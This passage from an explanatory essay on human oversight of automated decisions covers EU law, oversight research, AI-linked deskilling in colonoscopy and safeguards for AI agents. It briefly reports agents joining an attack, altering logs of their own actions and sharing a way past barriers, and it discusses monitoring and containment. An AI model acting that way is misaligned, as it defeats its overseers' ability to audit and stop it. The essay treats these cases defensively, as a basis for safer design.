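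Checking finished work more carefully won't solve this, because the fault may not be visible in the work. METR learned why agents had joined the attack by reading the reasoning they had written while working. That still leaves open how they came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators would need to find out:

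- the ability to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts of what the agents did
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data for similar incidents

METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to test whether those parts caused the behaviour. A reviewer who sees only an agent's output cannot do any of this.

### Someone to answer for the decision

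A bank whose lending software is right 99% of the time will still make 1,000 mistakes in every 100,000 decisions. Someone refused a loan because of another person's debts needs to learn the reason, find an employee with the authority to correct the mistake, and perhaps get compensation. The software may be able to explain the refusal and reverse it, but it has no money, so a person or a company has to pay any compensation.

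These duties don't require a person to make the original decision. A company can promise in advance to pay for its machine's errors, as the maker of the retinal screening system did, and employ staff to hear appeals. A person who only signs off each decision may be less able to explain it than an engineer with good records. Responsibility is therefore a strong reason to name an accountable organisation and provide a working appeals process, but only a weak reason to have a person make or approve each decision.

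European law has two main rules on the subject, and they work quite differently.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Decisions about a person by automated means alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | High-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring |
| What it requires | No such decisions, with some exceptions | A design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use |
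| When it applies | Since 25 May 2018 | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A nominal human decision-maker may not be enough to avoid the rule. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

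Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to replace the article's general ban with looser rules. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The final law has yet to be negotiated (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing article still applies.

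Article 14 is law but doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing it came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

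The European Commission's *Article 14* doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The system's provider must make it possible for the people in charge to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The rules are stricter for remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, though the law allows some exceptions for police and border control. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 exempts a machine merely because it makes fewer mistakes than people.

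Laws like these may do harm if the people they put in charge can't oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight those policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the assumption that an official will catch its mistakes, and can blame that official when a mistake gets through.

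Green would shift responsibility for oversight from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify including it in the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, Utah's medical board would have had a chance to object to the prescription pilot before the state signed the agreement.

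The experiments on human checkers support Green's diagnosis, at least for people who do the task worse than the machine. Article 14 is open to the same criticism, because making people aware of automation bias doesn't mean they will resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective". An agency could get some of the evidence Green wants by planting known errors among a checker's cases. If the checker catches 30 out of 100, the agency shouldn't describe that person as a safeguard against the other 70.

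Green's alternative, approval in advance, doesn't help someone who loses a benefit by mistake two years later, so the agency would still need people who can hear an appeal and reverse the decision. Voters may also approve a system that treats an unpopular group badly. Green was writing about governments, and a private bank has no electorate, so a regulator would have to approve its systems instead.

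### Losing the skill to take over

A person can take over from a machine only if they can still do its job. Doing the job is hardest when the machine is very good, because the person gets little practice and has to take over in the cases the machine could not handle.

The best-known evidence that AI may erode skill this quickly comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done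 without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At that rate, doctors would find an adenoma in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

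Lost skill may not explain the whole drop in detection. The study used existing records to compare different patients in different months, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period against 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials elsewhere have generally found that such software raises detection, so something else may have lowered the rates in both later groups.

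A better study would randomly assign doctors, rather than examinations, to work with or without AI for several months, and then test all of them without it. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not prove that AI damages it. Three months is also too short to show whether a real loss would grow, level off or disappear with practice.

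Even a proven loss of skill wouldn't always matter. Few people can still navigate by the stars, and most travellers are no worse off for it. If a machine performs better than people and is almost always available, its everyday benefit may far outweigh people's worse performance when it occasionally breaks down. Suppose AI raised a clinic's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 34%, but its doctors' rate without AI fell to 22%. The clinic would still find more adenomas overall than before as long as the software worked more than half the time.

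Keeping human skills matters more when people also have to judge the machine, or when a breakdown could be catastrophic. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until the software works again, but not emergency surgery. Programmers who understand little of the code an agent wrote face a similar problem when the agent can't repair it.

Occasional practice without the machine may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate on those fell. If they had lost skill, alternating between the two didn't prevent it. A clinic could have doctors examine part of the bowel unaided, then show them what the software would have marked so they can learn from what they missed. The study didn't test such training, and it would take time that clinics adopt AI partly to save.

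### What this means for design

Restricting what a machine can do is usually safer than relying on a person to notice in time when it does something wrong. An agent that researches medical spending needs to read published statistics but has no reason to run commands on a government server. It shouldn't be able to give itself more access, and the limits have to hold even if it tries to get around them.

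One barrier is rarely enough for a large number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of getting through a barrier, at least one almost certainly would. Adding a second, independent barrier with the same failure rate would cut the chance that any agent gets through both to about 11%. The real risk could be much higher, because an agent that finds a way out can share it with the others, as OpenAI's agents did.

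Actions that people can undo need less supervision than those they can't. A firm can let an agent edit a copy of a database, then have a person or a program compare it with the original before replacing the original. It can hold large payments for a day and keep deleted files for a month. But it can't recover personal data once the data has leaked, so it should be much more cautious about giving an agent access to such data, or should require approval each time. Under the earlier rule for when to check an agent's work, human review is most likely to be worthwhile for actions that can't be undone.

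Records are useful only if the agent can't change them and somebody looks at them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack altered the logs of their own actions, which is a good reason to store a second copy where they can't reach it. In the Australian case, OpenAI had the records but took up to 54 days to identify the breach in them. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency. Software can search the logs much faster than people, but the company still has to decide in advance who receives an alert, how quickly they must act, and when to inform anyone affected.

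Someone must also be able to stop the system safely. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, which isn't always the same as switching it off. Waymo's cars blocked streets when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut, and an agent that stops halfway through moving customers' accounts to a new system could leave some accounts in neither the old system nor the new one. Dividing such work into small steps that the firm can finish or undo makes stopping much less risky.

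A stop button helps only if someone knows there is a reason to press it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack had peaked. A faster tool could have suspended the agents automatically and left a person to decide whether to restart them. In a research test, a false alarm would waste only some computing time. A hospital can't suspend diagnosis as readily, so it would also need doctors who can still diagnose patients without the machine.
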